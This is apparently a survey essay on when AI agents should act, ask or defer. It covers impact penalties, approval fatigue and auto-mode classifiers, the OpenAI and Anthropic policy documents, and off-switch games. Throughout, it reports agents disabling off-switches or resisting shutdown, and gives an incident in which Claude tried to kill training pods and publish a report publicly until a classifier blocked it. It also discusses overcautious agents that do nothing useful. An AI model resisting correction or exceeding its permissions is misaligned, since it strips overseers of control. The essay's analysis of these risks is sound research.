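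A designer can also make an agent cautious without giving it any beliefs about what people want. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their method attainable utility preservation. The agent pursues the reward it has, but pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other, auxiliary goals. In state s, action a earns

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

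where R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after that action. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Spilling paint would lower one score to 2 and leave the other unchanged, so the penalty would be 8/20, or 0.4, times λ.

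The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilled paint or a broken machine interferes with many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue a random selection of them will probably stay able to pursue the right one. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

The comparison with doing nothing has to be made step by step. A robot might get a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and a penalty for how much the world differs from one in which it never acted. It would then do best to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because leaving the rescued vase alone then carries no penalty.

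The penalty also applies when the agent becomes better able to pursue its auxiliary goals. If only decreases were penalized, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, since it can achieve more of almost any goal while it is running. The version that looked only one step ahead still disabled its off-switch, because the full effect of doing so appeared later. Turner and colleagues suggest projecting the consequences of each action further into the future.

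### Pausing before the step that closes options

The attainable utility penalty is part of the reward, so it counts against any plan that includes a high-impact step, however useful the plan's first steps would be. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who made the objection about a robot that must learn about walls before baking a cake, apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. They also count only losses. The impact of an action is

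Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, a), 0)],

averaged over the objectives the agent considers possible. The agent takes the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a), in which the first Q is the expected score of the action and everything the agent plans to do afterwards.

Suppose a robot has to paint a wall, and its owner is equally likely to want white or blue. The right colour scores 10 and the wrong one 0. Painting the wall white scores 5 on average. It also has an impact of 5, because there is a ½ chance that the owner wants blue and the robot has lost the chance to score 10. Priming the wall first delays the job, which lowers the expected score to 4, but it has an impact of 0 because both colours are still possible.

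| Next action | Expected score | Impact | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the wall white | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Prime the wall | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot primes the wall and then waits, because the next step, choosing a colour, would still have an impact of 5. This gives its owner time to answer a question. If the penalty were part of the reward, as in the original method, priming and then painting would be worth 4 − 5, or −1, and the robot would not start.

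How long the robot hesitates depends on its confidence. If it were 95% sure of white, painting would score 9.5 minus an impact of 0.5, for a total of 9, while priming first would score 8.5, so it would paint at once. With these numbers and λ = 1, the robot pauses whenever it is less than 90% sure. If λ were below 0.2, it would paint the wall white without being sure that white was the right color.

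Counting only losses works for the wall, but it removes the protection against an agent resisting shutdown. The method also depends on the robot's list of possible objectives. If keeping the old mural isn't on the list, priming over it appears to have no impact.

### When the objective arrives later

In Turner and colleagues' delayed specification game, the human reveals the true objective only after some time, so the unsure agent should keep its options open. While it waits, it has to balance reward under the average objective against its ability to pursue other objectives later.

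If there is a fixed probability p of learning the objective at each step, Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy while waiting is the one that maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s),

with later steps discounted by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. Here R̄(s) is the average reward in state s, and V̄(s) is the average of the best results the agent could achieve from s under each possible objective.

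An agent should keep more options open when it expects to learn its objective soon. A taxi driver waiting for a booking faces a similar choice. Suppose the driver can earn 3 per turn delivering leaflets in a suburb or 1 waiting in the city centre. When a booking arrives, the driver can instead expect to make 10 from the suburb or 20 from the centre. If the chance of a booking is 5% per turn, expected earnings are 3.35 in the suburb and 1.95 in the centre. If it is 30%, they are 5.1 and 6.7. The driver should wait in the centre whenever the chance is above about 17%.

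The result justifies preserving options in general, but Turner and colleagues have not proved that attainable utility preservation is the best way to do it. They tested it by revealing a new objective after ten steps. In the crate world, the cautious agent outscored an ordinary one on 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In a world where the danger was bumping into a person, it did so on only 49%, and they could not explain the difference. On the objective the designers intended, it did much better in both worlds. It also lost very little when they reversed that objective, so it had not merely guessed which one they would choose.

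Keeping options open can also be dangerous, because the formula counts only the agent's options, not those of the people around it, and an agent can do more if nobody can stop it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions make it best for an agent to preserve its options and avoid being shut down. Russell's "empowering" actions, by contrast, expand what people can do.

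### Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent can also leave alone everything its user hasn't mentioned and ask about the few exceptions that would help, as in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's side-effect method. In their slides, a robot in a building with several doors, boxes and a carpet is told to "Turn off the switch". Its fallback is the best plan with no side effects, and it can then ask whether certain side effects are acceptable.

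Suppose the route with no side effects takes 20 minutes. Walking over the carpet would cut this to 8, and moving a box to 15. The robot has time to ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it takes 20 minutes, which is at most 5 longer than necessary, since the only other shortcut takes 15. If it asks about the box and the answer is no, it could take 12 minutes longer than necessary, since walking over the carpet might have been fine. Asking about the carpet is therefore the minimax regret choice. The robot never needs to ask about objects that are not in its way.

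Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) report in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* that their algorithm chooses better questions than the best existing shortcut and is much faster than a more exhaustive search. The safe route also limits how much the robot can gain by asking, as the unsent draft did for the assistant with two Bills. Asking saves the robot at most 12 minutes, so if its user is asleep it can take the long way round.

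The method works best when a room has a manageable number of features and the designer has listed the important ones. Every action changes something, even if it only moves dust on the floor, so someone has to decide which changes count. If every route has side effects that count, the robot can't start until its user answers.

### Staying close to familiar examples

An agent can also be cautious about how it interprets an instruction. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers an AI that learns what a burrito is from 20 examples and then has to make one. Many definitions fit the examples, and some also cover poisoned burritos, which nobody may have thought to show the AI and label as wrong. A conservative concept is a simple definition that fits the examples and covers as little else as possible, so an AI that used one would make a burrito much like those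 it had seen.

Yudkowsky also illustrates this with numbers. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, the simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers". "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and rules out far more. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" rules out everything else, but it is useless to an AI that has to produce a new example.

The same idea applies to plans. A conservative planner would cook the burrito in the usual way instead of inventing a new technology to assemble it. If an unusual step seemed much better, the planner could tell the user before taking it. Yudkowsky also suggests checking with the user when several simple concepts fit the training examples. If every photograph of a hidden tank was taken on a sunny day, an AI should ask whether it is supposed to find tanks or sunshine.

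In comments on the proposal, Christiano questions whether conservative concepts are needed. An AI could instead form a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make whatever is most likely to count as one, which would also steer it towards typical burritos. He adds that if people have a reliable way to check whether something is a burrito, a learning system will learn on its own which ones are sure to pass. If they don't, he sees little hope that the AI will extend the concept as they intended. He also notes that a conservative AI would be at a significant disadvantage against one without such limits.

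The choice between the two approaches depends partly on whether the AI's probabilities are reliable in unfamiliar cases. If the AI has never considered poison, both approaches protect the user only to the extent that the new burrito resembles the old ones.

### When caution does harm

Most of these methods need a safe default, and doing nothing is not always safe. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane endangers everyone behind it. An AI that tries to have as little impact as possible could also act to prevent change. The agent that broke a toy train to keep it still did this on a small scale. Yudkowsky warns that low impact must not mean freezing everything within reach, or altering people's brains so they don't notice what the AI has done.

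One reply is that the default doesn't have to be inaction. Shah and colleagues' agent preserved what people were trying to maintain, so it supplied the battery. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent found a different safe action when help was unavailable. Both approaches are better than a fixed rule of doing nothing, but they need evidence about the situation at hand, so they are weakest in new situations, where the agent most needs a safe default.

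The other main objection is that a cautious agent may be useless. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching it would have ended the run and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the net reward, 1 − λ, would have been negative. Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's proposal, doubts that any method that ignores what people value can both rule out every catastrophe and do enough useful work to replace other kinds of AI.

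Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the penalty automatically, raising it after each harmful action and lowering it after safe ones. This keeps the rate of harm close to a chosen target, but it doesn't help if the first harmful action does irreparable damage.

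A better reply is that caution and questions make up for each other's weaknesses. The robot that primed the wall has done some useful work and can still paint it either colour, though the job will take a little longer. Pausing there gives its owner time to choose before it paints, and asking gets it the one answer it needs to finish. Caution is therefore most attractive when much of the task is harmless under every interpretation of the objective and somebody will be available before the agent reaches the rest.

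Sometimes every option rules out another. For example, a hospital robot may find a patient's drip running low when the notes are unclear about whether to replace it. Either replacing it or letting it run out could be harmful. The robot should ask a nurse if one is nearby. If nobody can answer in time, it has no conservative action available and has to act on its best reading of the notes.

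## Acting on the best reading and being corrected afterwards

Most instructions leave out details that nearly everyone would fill in the same way. For example, a user might tell a coding agent to fix the spelling on a help page without mentioning the code samples. The agent doesn't need to ask about them. It can leave them alone, tell the user it did, and change them if the user objects. On this view, an agent should normally act on its best reading of an instruction and rely on the user to correct it afterwards.

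### When a correction is less trouble than a question

A question is useful only if the person can answer it. People often find out what they want by looking at a result, and in those cases a quick attempt gets a better answer than a question would. For example, a manager may have no opinion in advance on whether a report should open with a chart or a table, but may see at a glance that a draft opening with a table is wrong.

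Waiting for answers also takes time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. If a task includes 100 such actions and the user takes an average of three minutes to notice and approve each one, the agent is idle for five hours. If an agent stops to ask a question at 10 p.m. and its user doesn't read it until 9 a.m., the agent loses eleven hours, even if the answer is an obvious yes.

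The comparison between acting and asking can be written in the same terms as the value of information. Let e be the chance that the agent has misread the instruction and n the chance that the user notices the mistake. Let r be the trouble of putting right a mistake that the user notices, and h the harm done by one that nobody notices. Acting first then has an expected loss of

e · [n · r + (1 − n) · h].

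The agent should act first if the expected loss from acting on its best reading and being corrected afterwards is less than the loss from asking, including any time it spends waiting. Suppose all losses are measured in minutes, and a question takes two minutes of the user's time and always gets a correct answer. The agent should then act first if its expected loss from doing so is under two minutes.

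| Unclear point | Chance of misreading | Chance the user notices | Loss if noticed | Loss if unnoticed | Expected loss from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in a draft chart | 20% | 100% | 3 | – | 0.6 |
| Time zone in a sales report | 10% | 50% | 20 | 300 | 16 |
| Whether to delete old files for good | 2% | 100% | 1,000 | – | 20 |

The agent is least sure about the colours, but they are the only case where it should act without asking. REVOIR asked fewer questions when its user could correct it, for the same reason. An agent can also reduce the expected loss by choosing a milder action. If it moves the old files to a separate folder instead of deleting them, a mistake might take five minutes to fix, and the expected loss falls from 20 minutes to 0.1.

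### Approval fatigue

Asking too often also makes people stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Each needless question can make the necessary ones less useful by reducing the attention people give them.

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and made it the default on several paid plans that August. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, Claude Code sends it to a classifier, a separate automatic check for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals.

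Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence about whether users read the prompts, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most were probably safe and routine.

Anthropic contrasts this with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents one for approval. People may well think harder about a plan, since it concerns what they want done and not just whether a command is safe. But a plan also gives them more to object to. If each step independently had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject about 39% of 16-step plans without paying any more attention to each step.

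Users' settings are clearer evidence that people tire of the prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. An agent that asks about everything can therefore lead users to turn off its questions completely.

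The best evidence on attention comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

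The testers caught little that the classifier missed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and 110 would still have got through.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But even near the start, the testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six, so fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main explanation. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "approve", or may not have recognised the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own code. A developer guarding a live database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though the experiment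 can't show how many more.

A catch rate also has to be compared with the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. At Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, which suggests the classifier does not interrupt constantly.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates among all sessions could be very different. Users also chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have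 been doing riskier work.

Whether a prompt is worth showing depends on how attentive the reviewer is. Suppose an agent asks before every command, and one command in 500 would do damage that takes 500 minutes to repair. The average loss without review is then one minute per command. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session saves about 10 seconds per prompt, but one who catches 5% near the end saves only 3 seconds. If each prompt takes five seconds to read, it is worth showing at the start but not near the end. If the agent instead asked about only one command in 20, and these included all the dangerous ones, the average loss without review would be 20 minutes per prompt, and even the tired reviewer would save a minute each time.

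Approval fatigue is therefore a strong argument against asking about everything, but a much weaker one against ever asking. The evidence also concerns requests for permission to run commands, which are a form of deference, rather than clarifying questions. A user who approves "Allow this command?" without reading it might still read "Do you want the totals in London time or New York time?", because there is no default button to press. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions also won't detect an agent that is safely building the wrong thing.

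### What OpenAI tells its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models taking more consequential actions need to understand what people intend as well as interpret their specific instructions.

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. That version treats stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, the weakest of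 its levels of authority, which the context can implicitly override.

In a March 2026 post about the Model Spec, OpenAI says that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details itself, without asking about every one, while carefully controlling its real-world effects.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more detail on when to check. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report in the German trade press, describes a new section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays its user's bills automatically but asks first if a payee's bank details have changed. The user's standing instruction still covers the bill, but changed bank details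 are a common sign of fraud, and a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover.

The same section limits what an agent may infer from past behaviour. The agent should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and should keep what the user told it separate from what it has inferred. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction from someone of the same or higher authority. If an agent acting on its best reading stores a wrong inference as fact, the error can affect every later task.

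In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec. If a request is ambiguous, GPT should cover every reading where it can. It should check with people who might regret their request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

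Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, where nobody can override it, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. He regrets the change, though Anthropic's Claude Opus, which he consulted, thought it made no practical difference given what users could already permit. Another rule, which stays at the root level, requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

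These rules describe OpenAI's aims. KIberblick points out that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic sets out its intentions for Claude in a constitution, which it also uses in training. In *Claude's Constitution* (version of 21 January 2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. If a business that has built a product on Claude gives it ambiguous instructions, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation.

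Askell and colleagues warn that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. They say Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as putting its question to somebody or making its choices clear and easy to reverse, and keep working productively in the meantime. They ask for special caution about potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone. A pause for confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action.

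Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue more. For everyday tasks, this difference can seem larger than it is. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a desktop of 300 files and free some disk space, then goes to lunch. The agent can easily undo sorting the files into folders, but not permanently deleting the large videos.

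Under either document, the agent should sort the files without asking how the user likes folders arranged, and tell the user what it did. It should list the videos it proposes to delete and wait for confirmation before deleting them. The constitution is more explicit about what to do during the wait. Claude should ask as soon as it can and keep sorting in the meantime, so that the pause takes up as little of the lunch hour as possible.

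The documents may lead to different behaviour if the user adds "delete whatever you like, and don't ask me". Under the Model Spec, the user has explicitly set aside a user-level default, so the agent can delete the videos. It might still ask first if it found the only copy of a wedding video, because the user would probably regret losing it. Claude would have to reach a similar conclusion by judging what the user meant. The Spec's levels of authority make an agent's behaviour easier for a developer to predict, while a model that relies on judgement depends less on its designers having foreseen the case.

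Both companies also require their models to accept correction, and acting first would be much harder to defend without that requirement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. According to KIberblick, under the new Model Spec GPT should make its mistakes visible and must not evade correction or shutdown.

### When correction fails

Correction works only if somebody notices the mistake, and a user with approval fatigue who won't read a one-line prompt may not read a summary of six hours' work either. The sales report in the wrong time zone is a typical example of a mistake that is easy to miss, because every total looks plausible. The agent can make such mistakes easier to notice by putting its assumptions where the user will see them. For example, it can write "Totals use London time" at the top of the report, where it takes a second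 to read, because the user might not notice that assumption for months if it appears only in the code.

Late corrections also take more work. Suppose a coding agent guesses the time zone at the start and then writes 60 functions that depend on it. Correcting the guess immediately would take almost no work, but if the user corrects it at the end and each function takes five minutes to fix, the repair takes five hours. The agent should therefore show the user early results that depend on a doubtful guess, even if it keeps working.

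When the user is away, an agent has more reason to act first on steps that can be undone, but acting first on other steps becomes more dangerous. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and reviews their proposed code changes in the morning. This works because a proposed change has no effect until somebody accepts it. The risk is different when an agent can act directly on running systems. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The classifier stopped it. Had it not, a user who discovered the mistake the next morning would have been too late to save those jobs. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes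 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The argument for acting first is weakest when the harm falls on other people. A user can decide whether saving a few minutes is worth the risk of redoing their own work, but a colleague who receives a confidential file by mistake had no part in that choice and may never learn that an agent made it. An agent that considered only the inconvenience to its user would impose too many such risks on others. In another incident, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. If the report had gone online, Anthropic could have deleted it, but not the copies others had made.

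Some users already decide for themselves when Claude should ask before acting. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all the code he writes, often with three or four sessions running at once. When he has Claude review a colleague's code, he goes back to approving each action himself.

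## Whether the incentive to ask and defer lasts

Acting first is safe only if the agent keeps accepting correction. Developers can train it to do so, but an agent that is unsure of its objective may also have its own reason to accept correction, since a person who wants to stop it probably knows something it doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether this reason lasts. A capable agent will keep learning what people want, and may eventually conclude that it no longer needs to leave decisions to them.

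### The off-switch game

Much of the argument starts from a small model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot with a plan that would be worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
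- It can defer, by announcing the plan and waiting. The human then either allows the plan, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A rational human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average by deferring.

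In general, deferring to a rational human yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, this is at least E[U], the value of acting, and at least 0, the value of switching off. Deferring is better than both if the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which cannot hurt an ideal agent.

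The robot has an incentive to defer only if the human has a reason for pressing the switch. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing about U, and leaving the decision to the lightning would never be better than choosing the better option between acting and switching itself off.

The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of U. If its belief about U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, deferring is worth about 4 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 5, it is worth only about 0.04 more. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and will defer only if the human never makes a mistake.

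### When people make mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. In the first example, deferring is now worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the robot should still defer. But if it is 98% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring only 7.76, so it acts.

| Chance the plan is good | Act | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs 20% of the time | Best choice if the human errs |
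|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11 | 3 | −0.4 | Switch off |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | Defer |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | Act |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 7.76 | Act |

With this error rate, the robot should defer when it is between about 33% and 89% sure that the plan is good. Above that, it should act without permission. People would sometimes want a robot to do so. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

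Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. Let p be the probability that the plan is good, G its average gain if it is good, and L its average loss if it is bad. Let r₊ be the chance that the human decides correctly about a good plan, and r₋ the chance that the human decides correctly about a bad one. Acting is better than deferring when

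p · (1 − r₊) · G > (1 − p) · r₋ · L.

The left side is the gain the human would block by mistake, and the right side is the harm the human would rightly prevent. For the robot that is 98% sure, the left side is 1.96 and the right side is 0.32.

A confident robot therefore has a reason to bypass a human who often vetoes good plans. It has no such reason to bypass a human who approves everything, but deferring to that human is no better than acting without asking. In the 60% example, both are worth −2, so the robot should switch itself off.

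Deferring can also take up a person's time. At 98% confidence, deferring to a human who never errs is worth only 0.4 more than acting, so the robot will act without asking if interrupting the person would reduce the value by more than 0.4. Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that the main result depends on human feedback carrying no penalty. CIRL is the older name for an assistance game, and an agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

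### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, an assistant has some code that will delete unwanted files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

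| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has, so she should refuse on version 1.0, where the code does harm on average, and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because legacy code does little harm on version 2.0 and works on version 1.0, where the human would have refused it. Under the best strategy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

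Giving the human more information can reduce how often the assistant should ask. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two new types of code, the assistant should always ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average result is 1. If she sees the full number, the best strategy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. She can then make a good decision about the other type, but only if she knows the code is of that type. She knows this because the assistant asks only about that type.

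If the assistant told her which code it has, the human could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 5/3. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best strategies whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But when it can communicate only part of what it has observed, letting it say more sometimes makes it defer less. Real agents will often be in this position, because a person doesn't have time to read everything the agent has read.

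They also prove that an assistant never needs to defer to a human if it has observed everything the human has. An agent that keeps learning from people could eventually meet this condition.

### Fully updated deference

If an AI defers only because people know more about its objective, it can learn what they know and then stop deferring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

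Alexander imagines an AI with three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, but when a programmer lunges for the off switch, it concludes that blue paperclips are wrong. It could now make red paperclips, yellow staples or half of each, and any of these would on average achieve 50% of what is possible. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves. If the AI expects them to achieve, say, 60% of what it could achieve knowing the right theory, it should accept the shutdown. With 1,000 equally likely theories left, it should accept even if it expected people to achieve only 1%.

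Yudkowsky objects that the AI can do better by preventing the shutdown, finding out which theory is right, and then acting on it. By the AI's own estimate, this achieves 100%. Finding out may take only one question, about people's favourite colour, so an AI can keep asking questions after it has stopped deferring. If it expects to learn enough by next year, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown today, before it knows the answer.

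The same thing happens in the off-switch game. If the robot can discover for itself whether the plan is good, it will carry out only good plans, which is worth 6 in the first example, compared with 3.2 for deferring to a human who errs 20% of the time. If the robot's conclusions are correct, the human is better off too. The danger is that all its theories may be wrong. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, an AI that considers only Alexander's three theories cannot find this out, whatever they tell it.

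The AI defers because it thinks people's actions depend on what they want, and this same dependence allows it to learn their objective by observing them. A designer might try to preserve deference by making the AI believe that it cannot learn this way, but the AI would then have little reason to expect people to pursue their objective after switching it off, which would weaken its reason to defer.

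### Russell's replies

Russell thinks the argument misunderstands his proposal. An AI in an assistance game starts with many possible objectives, and while it can still learn more, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop investigating, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it. Russell himself accepts that uncertainty an agent can never reduce makes no difference to how it should behave. In the off-switch game, a robot paired with a fallible human stopped deferring at 89% confidence.

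Russell also applies the off-switch game to the option of staying on and observing. This is a plan like any other, so the AI should announce it and let people decide, unless it already knows what they would say. He sees no problem if observing is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, people may know of an objection, so the AI has a reason to listen.

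An agent unsure of its objective has reason to ask and defer if people never make mistakes and getting their decisions uses no resources. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example expects a shutdown to make things worse, so it would treat an order to shut down as a mistake. An AI confident that the order was a mistake would avoid asking, according to the rule that Wängberg and colleagues derived.

Russell then argues that an objective can be slightly wrong and still be good enough. If it differs from the true one by 0.1%, he expects people to get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Whether he is right depends on what the 0.1% measures. If the AI misjudges the value of every outcome by at most 0.1% of the scale, its choice can fall short of the best one by at most 0.2%. But if it correctly weighs 999 of the 1,000 things people care about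 and gives no weight to the last, breathable air, it would give up all the air for a small gain in anything else. Yudkowsky expects errors of this second kind because he thinks every learning rule anyone can currently state would lead an AI to an objective far from human values.

Russell says that writing a procedure for learning human values is real progress, and compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky accepts that a correct procedure is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he says it would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, rather than one that let people stop it. If the designers made a mistake in the procedure, he argues, the AI would resist their attempts to fix it.

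Alexander does not say whether Russell or Yudkowsky is right. He suggests that Yudkowsky's objection succeeds if an AI can end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct, and that Russell's replies succeed otherwise.

### Agents with a mistaken model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs agents with this problem. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is real and advises the agent. But 10% of the time a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent calculates the −50 as +54.

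The faulty agent is still unsure which case it is in and can still learn this from the human. But it expects the risky action to be better in both cases, so it ignores the advice. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No other result is higher than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent sees no reason to obey it. Carey then considers three repairs:

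- **Forced obedience.** Designers can program the agent to obey every shutdown order. The human can then stop the faulty agents in time, and the average result rises to 0.9. But if there is a route on which nobody can give the order, a faulty agent will take it.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty agents now shut down, but so do the sound ones, and the average result is 0.
- **A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned.** This makes the agent roughly indifferent to shutdown, so a tiny advantage can decide what it does. If it could use the parts of its off switch for something else, it would avoid the switch.

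Carey says a wrong prior can cause the same failures. The theorem about deferring assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct, but people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong with the agent. He would prefer agents that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, for example, that one small, verified part of the program works.

Freedman and Gleave reply that any method can fail if somebody implements it wrongly, although some methods are more fragile than others. This is a reasonable defence of using assistance games to decide when to ask questions, but a weaker defence of relying on them for shutdown, because a single error can both make the agent dangerous and remove its reason to stop.

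### Incomplete preferences and a separate rule for shutdown

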